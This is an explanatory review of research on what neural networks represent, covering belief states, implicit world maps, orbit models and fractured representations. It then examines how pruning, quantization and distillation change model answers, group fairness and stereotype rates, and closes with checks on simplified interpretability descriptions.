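| Tokens so far | What the observer can infer about the next step | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any of the three steps, equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| 1, then 0 | "Emit 0" or "emit 1", equally likely | 50% | 25% |
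| 0, then 1 | Certainly the coin toss | 50% | 100% |

The three belief states agree about the next token and disagree about the one after it.

A belief about three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, the points for all histories form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on Mess3 sequences. The training data contained only the tokens.

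They then calculated the correct belief state b for every input and recorded a vector a of 64 activations from the residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that made Wa + c as close as possible to b. The points Wa + c closely reproduced the fractal.

With 64 numbers to combine, a regression might find a pattern that isn't there. Shai and colleagues therefore fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, where the error was similar. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the center of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone didn't produce it.

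Mess3 is an easy case in one respect, because different belief states also tend to give different next-token predictions. A second process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR, has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between the belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

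The regression worked for this process only when Shai and colleagues concatenated the activations from all layers. It failed on each layer alone, including the last. The last layer only has to produce the next token's probabilities, so it doesn't need distinctions that don't affect them. Someone who examined only this layer might have wrongly concluded that the network had merged the states.

Next-token training can preserve these distinctions because it scores a prediction at every position. In the three-symbol machine, a network that merged the two histories would make worse predictions one step later. The theory implies that a recurrent network, which carries forward a single stored state, can perform optimally only if that state contains everything needed to predict the whole future. Shai and colleagues mention follow-up work that found the same belief geometry in recurrent networks.

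The argument is weaker for transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the XOR process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Their result therefore describes what training produced. They didn't test whether the network uses the belief states to predict.

### Losses that build up over repeated compression

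Some systems, such as a language model that keeps rewriting a summary of a long conversation, compress the same information many times, so small losses can add up. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What to Preserve in Recursive Computation*, propose checking each compression against nearby events instead of waiting for the final answer. Each compressed state should keep all the information the uncompressed state has about two events, one attached to the current step and one to the next.

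If the computation has a suitable tree structure, zero loss at every step provably implies zero loss about the final target. With small losses, the average change in the final probabilities is at most the square root of half the total loss, measured in nats. For example, ten steps that each lose 0.001 nats can change the probability of any final outcome by at most about 7 percentage points on average. The reverse doesn't hold, because a system can preserve the final answer while merging states with different local predictions.

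The training method uses an estimate of these losses, so the guarantee doesn't automatically cover the trained systems. On one robot-control task, over three training runs, the success rate was 11.7% with the method and 1.7% for the same system without it.

### Street maps recovered from taxi directions

Shai's networks kept more information than they needed for their next prediction. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found networks that predicted the next token almost perfectly but treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

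"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a version of Connect-4 to explain why good next-token predictions are weak evidence that a model has learned the true structure. Players drop disks into seven columns, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random and ignores the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

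Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations, using two tests for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The compression test detects irrelevant history that the network failed to discard, by checking whether the network accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test detects needed information that the network did discard, by checking whether, for two sequences that lead to different states, the network correctly identifies continuations that are valid after one but not the other.

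The main experiment turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences containing an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. For all three, the most probable next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time.

| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) |
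|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A perfect map | | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A variable can be readable from a network without determining which continuations the network accepts. A linear probe usually found the taxi's location in the first network, but the network seldom accepted the same continuations after two different routes to the same location.

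The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then forced detours by replacing some of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% it fell to 6%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes about half the time with 75% of its turns replaced.

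Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a map from the routes that the random-walk network generated. The algorithm used real streets wherever it could, but still had to add streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over others. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's errors were not just occasional slips.

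The tests are demanding for the two networks trained on shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues define recovering the map as accepting every legal route, but training never rewarded these networks for accepting legal routes that were wasteful. This may partly explain their low distinction scores. It is a weaker explanation for the compression failures, since the best way onward from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

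### A faithful map that the network misreads

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network. They concluded instead that the network has a faithful map and that its errors come from failing to track its position on that map.

They averaged the network's activations at each intersection, then identified the taxi's location on new rides by finding the nearest average. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network uses this information, they subtracted the vector for the taxi's current intersection and added the vector for a second one. In 200 test scenes, the network then chose the right move for the second intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used vectors for random intersections.

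Streets were somewhat harder to find. Beckmann and colleagues added the vector for an intersection, supplied a move, and checked which intersection's vector grew most. For 76.6% of streets, that was the correct next intersection. They also found a separate "goal compass" that encodes the direction of the destination. Removing it left the moves legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

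The errors seem to come from overlap between the vectors for more than 4,500 intersections, which are crowded into a small part of the activation space. On unusual rides, especially long ones still far from the destination, the signal for the current location weakens and the wrong intersection can become the most active. The map-drawing experiment used many such rides, with origins and destinations typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training.

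Beckmann and colleagues also reran the compression test and inspected 146 pairs of routes. The network located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. So the network had discarded the irrelevant history by the end of the routes, and the failures arose during the continuations.

As a final check, they repeatedly strengthened the vector for the correct location during each ride. This raised the share of fully legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The improvement supports their explanation, but much of the compression failure remained.

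Their defense covers only networks trained on random walks. They could reliably identify 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on noisy shortest routes. These figures are much lower than the probe accuracies above partly because they count intersections that pass a 90% threshold, while the probe accuracies are averages over positions. Even so, Vafa's conclusion seems right for these two networks.

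The training objective also mattered. In a smaller network trained on random walks, Beckmann and colleagues could predict the next intersection 81.9% of the time from the current one and a move. The figure was 94.8% in a network of the same size that was also trained to predict its own next internal state.

### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

A network might represent its world well and still be unable to apply that representation to anything new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by training a network on one task, briefly retraining it on a small dataset for another, and examining how it generalizes. If the network has learned the true state of the world, it should give similar answers for inputs that represent the same state and be able to give different answers for inputs that represent different states.

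Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. In Newton's theory, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers then retrained the transformer to predict this force, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other 99% were poor.

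They then retrained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to describe its predictions. Five random samples of solar systems gave five different laws:

| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
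| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the network failed to find Newton's law but attribute the failure to how the data were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Every token starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. In the trained network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors had an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud, which made the distance r, and therefore 1/r², difficult to calculate.

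In small experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned coordinates grew with the number of bins to the power 1.33 and shrank with the amount of data to the power 1.15. At those rates, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same.

They recommend using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the training examples so that small errors don't accumulate. What the network learns then depends on how much history it can use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the past positions, as Kepler did. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it represented forces, which makes sense because a planet's last two positions are enough to determine the next one over short time steps. Both methods predict orbits well, so they can't be distinguished by their accuracy on orbits, but only the second contains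 the information needed to answer questions about forces.

The force test may also require information that orbits barely contain. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, although the force on the heavy one is greater. The comparison model received the masses directly, while the transformer received only positions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five recovered laws don't depend on distance.

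### Grouping states by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Othello, a board game in which a player's legal moves depend on the whole board. Trained networks nearly always chose legal moves but generalized poorly when retrained to predict other facts about the board. When they retrained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Networks also tended to give similar answers for different boards that shared their legal moves. This resembles merging the two histories in the three-symbol machine, which does not worsen predictions of the next step.

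This result seems to conflict with Shai's, but Beckmann and colleagues showed how both could be true. In the taxi network, intersections with the same legal moves have similar vectors, and these groups formed before individual intersections became distinguishable. In the finished network, nearly every intersection was still identifiable, so states can be close together without being merged. A network retrained on a few examples may therefore learn the large differences between groups and miss the small ones within them, though nobody has shown that this happens in Othello.

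The grouping also helps the taxi network. If the network confuses two intersections with the same legal moves, its next turn is still legal, and it can often recover its true location from the previous few positions.

### The same picture from two different networks

In the street-map and orbit experiments, researchers found the missing structure by asking better questions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every possible input. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color, so its entire behavior is one picture, in this case a skull.

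The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favorite pictures from a set of 15 and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that produced them. Kumar and colleagues made the second by starting from random weights in the same architecture and using ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

Each neuron's activation across all the pixels also forms a picture, so we can see how a network builds the image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer, and the later layers preserve it. The gradient-trained network shows this symmetry only at its output. Changing single weights in the Picbreeder network produced orderly variations, such as a wider mouth or a wink, while similar changes to the other network distorted the skull.

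Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores one regularity in several separate pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce it in large networks too.

The difference remained when they looked at other combinations of neurons and changed the weights in random directions. This answers the objection that the regularity might be there but spread across such combinations. Standard ReLU networks trained on the skull were also fractured, so the fracturing does not depend on the unusual activation functions, such as sines and Gaussians, that Picbreeder networks use.

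However, the comparison favors Picbreeder. The skull is a picture that its network happened to produce and that people chose because they liked it, so a tidy way of drawing it was certain to exist in that network. Gradient descent had to copy the finished picture. Its training data included every pixel, so representing the symmetry offered no advantage. Kumar and colleagues present the work as a position paper about a toy domain and do not claim that Picbreeder's search is better in general.

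For the task of drawing this skull, the networks' internal organization doesn't matter as long as the picture is right. The difference appears only when someone alters the networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the fractured case as representations that agree on observed data and disagree under intervention. If the task scope includes adapting a network to draw other skulls, the weight changes suggest that the fractured network would be a worse starting point, although they don't measure how well either network learns a new picture.

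### From small worlds to large models

Shai's networks had room for the full belief state, since a belief about three hidden states needs two dimensions and the network had 64. Shai and colleagues expect that for natural language, or even board games, the full belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A large model would have to compress it, and they leave open which distinctions it would keep. The taxi network is an intermediate case in which thousands of locations shared a limited space. It kept nearly all of them but made errors on rides unlike those in training.

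The choice of training data may matter at any scale. Training on random walks produced a much better map than training on efficient routes. Likewise, in the 2024 tests, an Othello network trained on randomly generated games passed, while one trained on championship games failed. Like taxi drivers and Othello champions, people write for a purpose, so their text might cover some of the structure behind it poorly. But language models are trained on text that is far more varied than one city's taxi rides.

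Direct evidence from language models is old and limited. Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but when two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it often judged the same new statement differently depending on which set it was given (it scored only 0.21 for compression). Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but failed all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that the model used different mechanisms for the same sum. Far more capable models have since replaced both, so we can infer little about current systems from either result.

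Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors become rarer as models grow, but argue that the fractured organization could persist without them. Testing that claim requires looking inside the models. But nobody has a language model with the same behavior and a known, orderly structure to compare them with, as researchers had with the Picbreeder skull.

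## Before-and-after tests of pruned, quantized and distilled models

Developers often shrink a trained network before releasing it, and they usually defend this by showing that its average benchmark score hardly changed. When researchers have no known ground truth to test against, such as a street map, they can use the original network as the reference. They give both networks the same inputs and see which answers change.

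### How the three methods work

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, so they no longer affect the output. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, did this in stages during training, which let the remaining weights adjust. Retraining a large language model is expensive, so methods such as SparseGPT and Wanda prune a finished model layer by layer. They run a small sample of text through each layer and try to keep its outputs close to the originals.

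Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. With 4 bits, there are 16 allowed values. Suppose the weights 0.54, −0.36, −0.16 and 0.42 share a step size of 0.1. The 4-bit version stores the whole numbers 5, −4, −2 and 4, and the computer multiplies them by 0.1 when it needs the weights. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, but removing a bit roughly doubles the step size.

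Suppose the decision is "yes" when the weights an input switches on have a positive sum. Input A switches on the first three weights, and input B switches on all four.

| Weights | Sum for A | Sum for B |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.54, −0.36, −0.16, 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Quantized: 0.5, −0.4, −0.2, 0.4 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Smallest weight pruned: 0.54, −0.36, 0, 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Rounding changes the answer for A, which was a close call, but not for B.

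Real quantized models mix several precisions. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) measured a "2-bit" version of the language model Qwen3.6-27B and found an average of 2.79 bits per weight, because its maker had kept some parts at higher precision. Across the versions measured, the average was 11 to 40% above the labeled number of bits.

Distillation trains a smaller network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student usually learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as the correct labels. If the teacher gives a photograph a 70% chance of being a husky, 29% a wolf and 1% a teapot, those probabilities contain information about which classes look alike, which the label "husky" does not. The student has its own weights, and training rewards it only for matching the teacher's outputs. The two skull networks showed that very different internal computations can produce matching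 outputs.

### How much of the storage is spare

Compression can greatly reduce the storage an image network needs with little effect on its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 32-bit weights. Storing the weights in 8 bits lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 76.5%, and pruning half of them instead lowered it to 75.9%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, pruning 90% of another network's weights lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

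Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much storage language models use for facts. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models from scratch on short biographies. Because the facts were random, the researchers could count the information in them, about 47 bits per person excluding the name. The biographies also named the city where each person worked, which added no bits because it followed from the employer. They used each trained model's accuracy to calculate the fewest bits it could have stored.

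After training had presented each fact 1,000 times, models held about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. With only 100 presentations, the figure was about 1 bit. Allen-Zhu and Li then quantized the fully trained models:

| Precision of each weight | Knowledge stored per weight | Share of the storage |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 bits | 13% |
| 8 bits | 2 bits | 25% |
| 4 bits | 0.7 bits | 18% |

At least half of the 16-bit storage was therefore not needed to store knowledge. Four bits could still hold 2 bits of knowledge, so the loss at that precision may be due to the rounding method. Allen-Zhu and Li used only one rounding method, GPTQ, and left others to future research.

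*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) cites a higher estimate, made by Morris and colleagues in 2025, of about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models. Li also tested whether newer models store facts more efficiently, using 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.91). Among 100 models with known release dates, newer models did not clearly answer more questions correctly than older ones of the same size.

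On reasoning benchmarks, by contrast, small new models often match much larger old ones. Li's explanation is that a model can work out many answers from general rules, but not the year an obscure museum opened. Picking one year out of about 500 takes 9 bits, which the model has to store however good its methods are. The close fit between size and score may be partly due to Li dropping questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right.

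### Recalling facts and using the prompt

If facts need storage that general skills don't, pruning should damage the recall of facts first. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* on six models with up to 33 billion weights. They compared questions that a model must answer from memory with tasks that depend on in-context learning, which means using information or examples from the prompt.

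They recorded how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value, for example from 60% to below 57%.

| Task | Weights they could remove |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions from memory | 30% |
| Web questions from memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a helpful passage | 50% |
| Search-engine questions with a helpful passage | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that contradicts the true answer | 70% |
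| Learning a simple classification rule from examples | 60% |

In the task with contradictory passages, the model had to give the passage's answer even though its training data supported a different one, so it could not succeed from memory. However, losing memorized facts might improve its score, because a model that no longer stores the true answer can't give it by mistake. The classification task avoids this problem because its examples follow an invented rule that the model could not have memorized.

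Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same pattern, so it isn't just a side effect of pruning. The percentages may not apply to current models, which are much more capable, but Li's results suggest that facts still take up space in a model. A company that always supplies the relevant documents could therefore prune more heavily than one that relies on the model's memory.

### What pruned image networks forget

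Two networks trained from different random starting weights disagree about some images even without compression. To separate this from the effect of pruning, Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks at each pruning level. They counted an image as affected if the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from that among the 30 unpruned ones. This method doesn't require correct labels.

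They also checked whether accuracy on each class changed by a different amount from overall accuracy. These are the results for ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes:

| Version | Accuracy | Affected images | Classes with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (32-bit) | 76.7% | | |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 2,019 | 58 |
| 8-bit weights | 76.5% | 2,093 | 119 |
| 30% pruned | 76.5% | 1,819 | 68 |
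| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 5,136 | 637 |

The smallest effects may be mostly noise. At the study's 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would show a difference by chance. Storing weights in 16 bits hardly changes a network, yet it affected more images than 30% pruning did. This suggests that around 2,000 images are so ambiguous that even tiny changes can alter the majority answer. Noise can't explain the results at 90% pruning, where more than half the classes changed significantly.

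The affected images were already difficult for the unpruned networks, which at the 90% level got only 40% of them right, compared with 81% of the others. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) compared both kinds of network on affected images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Pruning 99% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 91.0%. On the affected photographs, the paper reported that accuracy dropped by 46% for the unpruned networks and 53% for the pruned ones, so pruning made these images harder, but most of the difficulty was there before.

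To find out what the affected ImageNet images had in common, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images without knowing which were affected.

| Description | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Classes that are hard to tell apart, such as rock crab and fiddler crab | 44% | 9% |
| Several objects | 59% | 40% |
| Wrong or inadequate label | 20% | 9% |
| Blur or other corruption | 14% | 14% |
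| Drawing, sculpture or other abstract form | 6% | 3% |

A changed answer after compression doesn't always mean that the network lost something useful. If a photograph shows a canoe and a paddle but the label allows only one, switching between them is harmless for most purposes. Confusing two species of crab, however, is a loss for anyone who needs to tell them apart.

Pruning also did damage that didn't show up on the ordinary test images. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 5% of its original value. On photographs with scattered black and white pixels, it fell by 40%, from 42.2% to 25.3%.

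### Unequal effects across groups

The CelebA networks predicted whether a person was blond. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs and blond women 14%, and the unpruned networks failed to recognize 63% of blond men. If the test photographs have the same mix, a pruned network could miss every blond man and lose only 0.3 percentage points of overall accuracy relative to the unpruned networks.

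The 2020 paper by Hooker and colleagues reports errors for groups defined by CelebA's labels for sex and age. Applying its percentage increases to the original error rates gives these figures for networks with 95% of their weights removed:

| Group | Original error | Error after pruning | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.30% | 6.61% | 25% |
| Men | 2.37% | 2.95% | 24% |
| Women | 7.15% | 8.91% | 25% |
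| Younger people | 5.17% | 6.24% | 21% |
| Older people | 5.73% | 7.78% | 36% |
| Younger men | 2.28% | 2.46% | 8% |
| Older men | 2.50% | 3.73% | 49% |

Pruning clearly affected older people more, especially older men. The comparison between men and women depends on which mistakes we count. Hooker and colleagues emphasize that the rate of wrongly calling men blond rose by 50%, compared with 6% for women. But the rate for men was very low to begin with, so it rose by only half a percentage point. The share of blond women whom the networks failed to identify as blond rose by about 8 percentage points, from about 19% to 27%. A requirement for equal treatment would have to specify the type of mistake and whether to measure relative or absolute increases.

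The unpruned networks were already less accurate for some groups than for others, so a comparison has to include those networks. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), a later study that also used CelebA, found that both pruned and unpruned networks exaggerated associations in the training data. It also warns that some CelebA labels are unreliable, because people have trouble judging whether somebody has a "pointy nose" and cropping often removes neckties from the photographs.

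### Answers that change while the score stays the same

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After compression, 5 of those 70 answers are wrong, and 5 of the other 30 are right. The score is still 70%, but 10 answers have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls these changes flips. A change from one wrong answer to another doesn't count as a flip.

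Compressing a model can turn wrong answers right (gains) and right answers wrong (losses). The change in the number of correct answers equals gains minus losses, and the number of flips equals gains plus losses, so readers who have both figures can calculate the gains and losses separately.

Dutta and colleagues tested six ways of quantizing the Llama 2 and Yi chat models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only the method that stored weights in 8 bits and left activations at 16 bits caused almost no flips. As they pruned more of a Llama 2 model, flips increased steadily while accuracy barely changed.

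Gains and losses nearly cancel even though a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's two most likely options. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the largest Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One kind of 4-bit quantization changed 13.2% of its wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones. With four options, at least about a third of the changed wrong answers should become correct.

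Small margins also explain why rounding changed the answer for input A but not for input B. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) builds on this idea and argues that the number of changed decisions depends on how many margins lie close to zero. Two models can therefore have equally large changes in their probabilities but different numbers of changed decisions.

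A flip is weak evidence that compression removed information, because the original model may have been almost undecided. Some answers can change without compression, because batching the questions differently slightly alters rounding. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small models that choose between options, measures this by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and input orders. The number of flips in those reruns is a baseline for judging the number after compression.

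Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if the benchmark closely resembles the model's intended task. They argue that flips matter for other tasks, because models with more flips tended to write worse answers. GPT-4 scored the largest Llama 2 model's answers to 80 two-part prompts at 7.43 out of 10 before compression, 7.06 with 8-bit quantization and 7.02 with 4-bit. In one answer, the 4-bit model included books from 1954 in a list that was supposed to start after 1980.

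The evidence from these scores is mixed, though. The middle-sized Llama 2 model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81 after compression with the same 4-bit method. Dutta and colleagues attribute this rise to noise in GPT-4's scoring, but noise of that size could also explain much of the larger model's decline.

Multi-step reasoning was especially sensitive in these older models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, 12 to 30% of answers flipped. Ferrara's results for Qwen3.6-27B look much better, with accuracy falling only from 98.7% at 16 bits to 96.7% at about 1 bit. He didn't report flips, but every flip requires a wrong answer either before or after compression, so at most 1.3% + 3.3% = 4.6% of answers can have flipped. The low figure may be due as much to how easy the benchmark now is for such models as to how well their reasoning withstands compression. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version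 of MMLU, the same model fell from 94.7% to 87.7%.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Ferrara mainly wanted to know whether standard safety checks miss harmful effects of quantization. He tested whether Qwen3.6-27B refused harmful requests at several precisions, and he also ran it on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. These questions don't give enough information to decide, and a biased model picks the stereotyped answer. He also gave the model 320 open-ended requests in eight languages, such as one for advice on timekeeping at workshops in Lisbon and Havana. Other language models judged whether its answers endorsed a stereotype.

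| Measurement | 16 bits | 5.24 bits | 2.79 bits | 1.13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Avoided bias in multiple choice | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Stereotypes, judged by Claude Sonnet-5 | not tested | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Stereotypes, judged by Qwen3-8B | not tested | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

The safety check results hardly changed, while Claude labelled 24 to 27% of the open-ended answers as stereotyped. But Ferrara did not run the open-ended test at 16 bits, so the original model might have produced just as many stereotypes. The test therefore doesn't show that quantization caused them, even though the paper describes increased bias as quantization's main side effect. The results do show that a model can pass the usual checks and still give many answers that a judge considers stereotyped.

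The rate was roughly flat across the compressed versions when Claude was the judge, but it almost doubled when the judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model from the same family as the one under test. Ferrara therefore calls the increase provisional. In a separate sample of 160 answers, Claude and another independent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed 85% of the time, while Qwen3-8B's verdicts were uncorrelated with either judge's.

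Some of the published examples are also debatable. In one, a user asked for a speech praising the dedication of colleagues, including some from Bolivia and Ecuador, and the judges counted the resulting praise as a stereotype. In another, the user wanted lines for a prejudiced character in a novel. The 5.24-bit version refused and the 1.13-bit version complied, which is closer to a change in refusals than to volunteering a stereotype. Other cases are clearer, such as a portrait of a student that linked his discipline to Korea.

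A different prompt set, CEB, provides better evidence that compression increases bias. When precision fell from 5.24 to 2.79 bits, the bias rate rose from 13.5% to 23.0% as judged by Claude and from 3.5% to 21.9% as judged by Qwen3-8B. This comparison also lacks a 16-bit baseline, but both judges found an increase. In five other model families, Ferrara found no clear change between 8-bit and 2-bit versions, although the samples were small.

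*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three models on multiple-choice bias questions and included 16-bit baselines. As precision fell, stereotyped answers increased and the models became less likely to answer "unknown". According to Ferrara's summary, 3-bit quantization produced stereotyped answers to between 6 and 21% of the questions that previously had none. This figure leaves out any improvements, because those questions could only get worse. Still, the overall rise in stereotyped answers suggests that not every model's multiple-choice scores are as stable as Qwen3.6-27B's.

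Ferrara's proposed explanation again involves margins. Safety training directly rewards refusing harmful requests, so a model may do this by a wide margin, but it may avoid stereotypes in ordinary conversation by a narrower one. Letting Qwen3.6-27B reason before answering roughly halved its stereotype rate, as measured by Qwen3-8B, but made almost no difference for a Gemma model. The results so far are consistent with the explanation, but nobody has tested it by measuring the margins for these answers.

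The policy article *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends that safety evaluations state the precision of the version tested and include open-ended questions in several languages. This is sensible even if the trend with compression turns out to be weak. The article also claims that precision labels are off by a factor of 3 to 14, but in *QuantiBias* that range describes how much quantization shrinks a model, and the labels were off by 11 to 40%.

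### What a comparison can miss

Comparing a compressed model with its original works on any input, even unlabeled ones. Hooker and colleagues suggest ranking images by how much the compressed and uncompressed networks disagree, then asking an expert to inspect the top of the list. On CelebA at 90% pruning, accuracy was only 50% on the top 1% of images, compared with 94% overall. The ranking can expose a problem affecting a group of people that nobody had thought to test separately.

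But comparing a model before and after compression can't detect mistakes that both versions make. If the 16-bit Qwen model had given the same stereotyped answers as its compressed versions, the comparison would have shown no difference. A developer who wants few stereotypes needs to measure them directly, and also needs the baseline to find out what compression changed.

Even if none of 1,494 answers changes, we can be 95% confident only that the rate of change is below about 0.2% for questions drawn in the same way. The rate could be higher for other kinds of questions. Tests on ordinary photographs gave little indication that pruned networks would do badly on noisy ones, and MMLU scores don't measure how well a model follows instructions in a long conversation.

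This could be a greater problem for distillation, because a student model may never learn a skill that its training examples don't require. Hooker, Dutta, Jin and Ferrara all tested pruned or quantized models, so their results provide little direct evidence about distilled models.

When a compressed model fails, a second test can help identify what it lost. If the model can't recall who wrote a novel, a researcher can ask again with a passage that names the author. A correct answer would suggest that the model has lost access to the fact but can still read and use the passage. Supplying documents might then fix the problem, but a model that fails even with the passage needs a different repair.

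## Tests of simplified descriptions of a model

Before-and-after tests show which of a model's answers changed, but not how the model arrives at them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, usually by describing the computation with something much smaller, such as a few directions in the network's activations or a short rule. These descriptions are lossy, so what they omit needs checking too.

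### Explained variance and what the output uses

Suppose a layer's activation has two independent coordinates, a₁ and a₂, with means of zero and variances of 99 and 1, and the network's output is a₂. A researcher who wants to summarize the activation with one number might use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, in this case a₁. Keeping a₁ and replacing a₂ with its mean explains 99% of the variance but makes the output 0 for every input. Keeping only a₂ instead explains 1% of the variance and reproduces every output exactly.

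The percentages also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the layer multiplied a₂ by 100 and the next layer divided it by 100, the network would compute the same function. But a₂ would now have a variance of 10,000 and be the coordinate that explains 99%.

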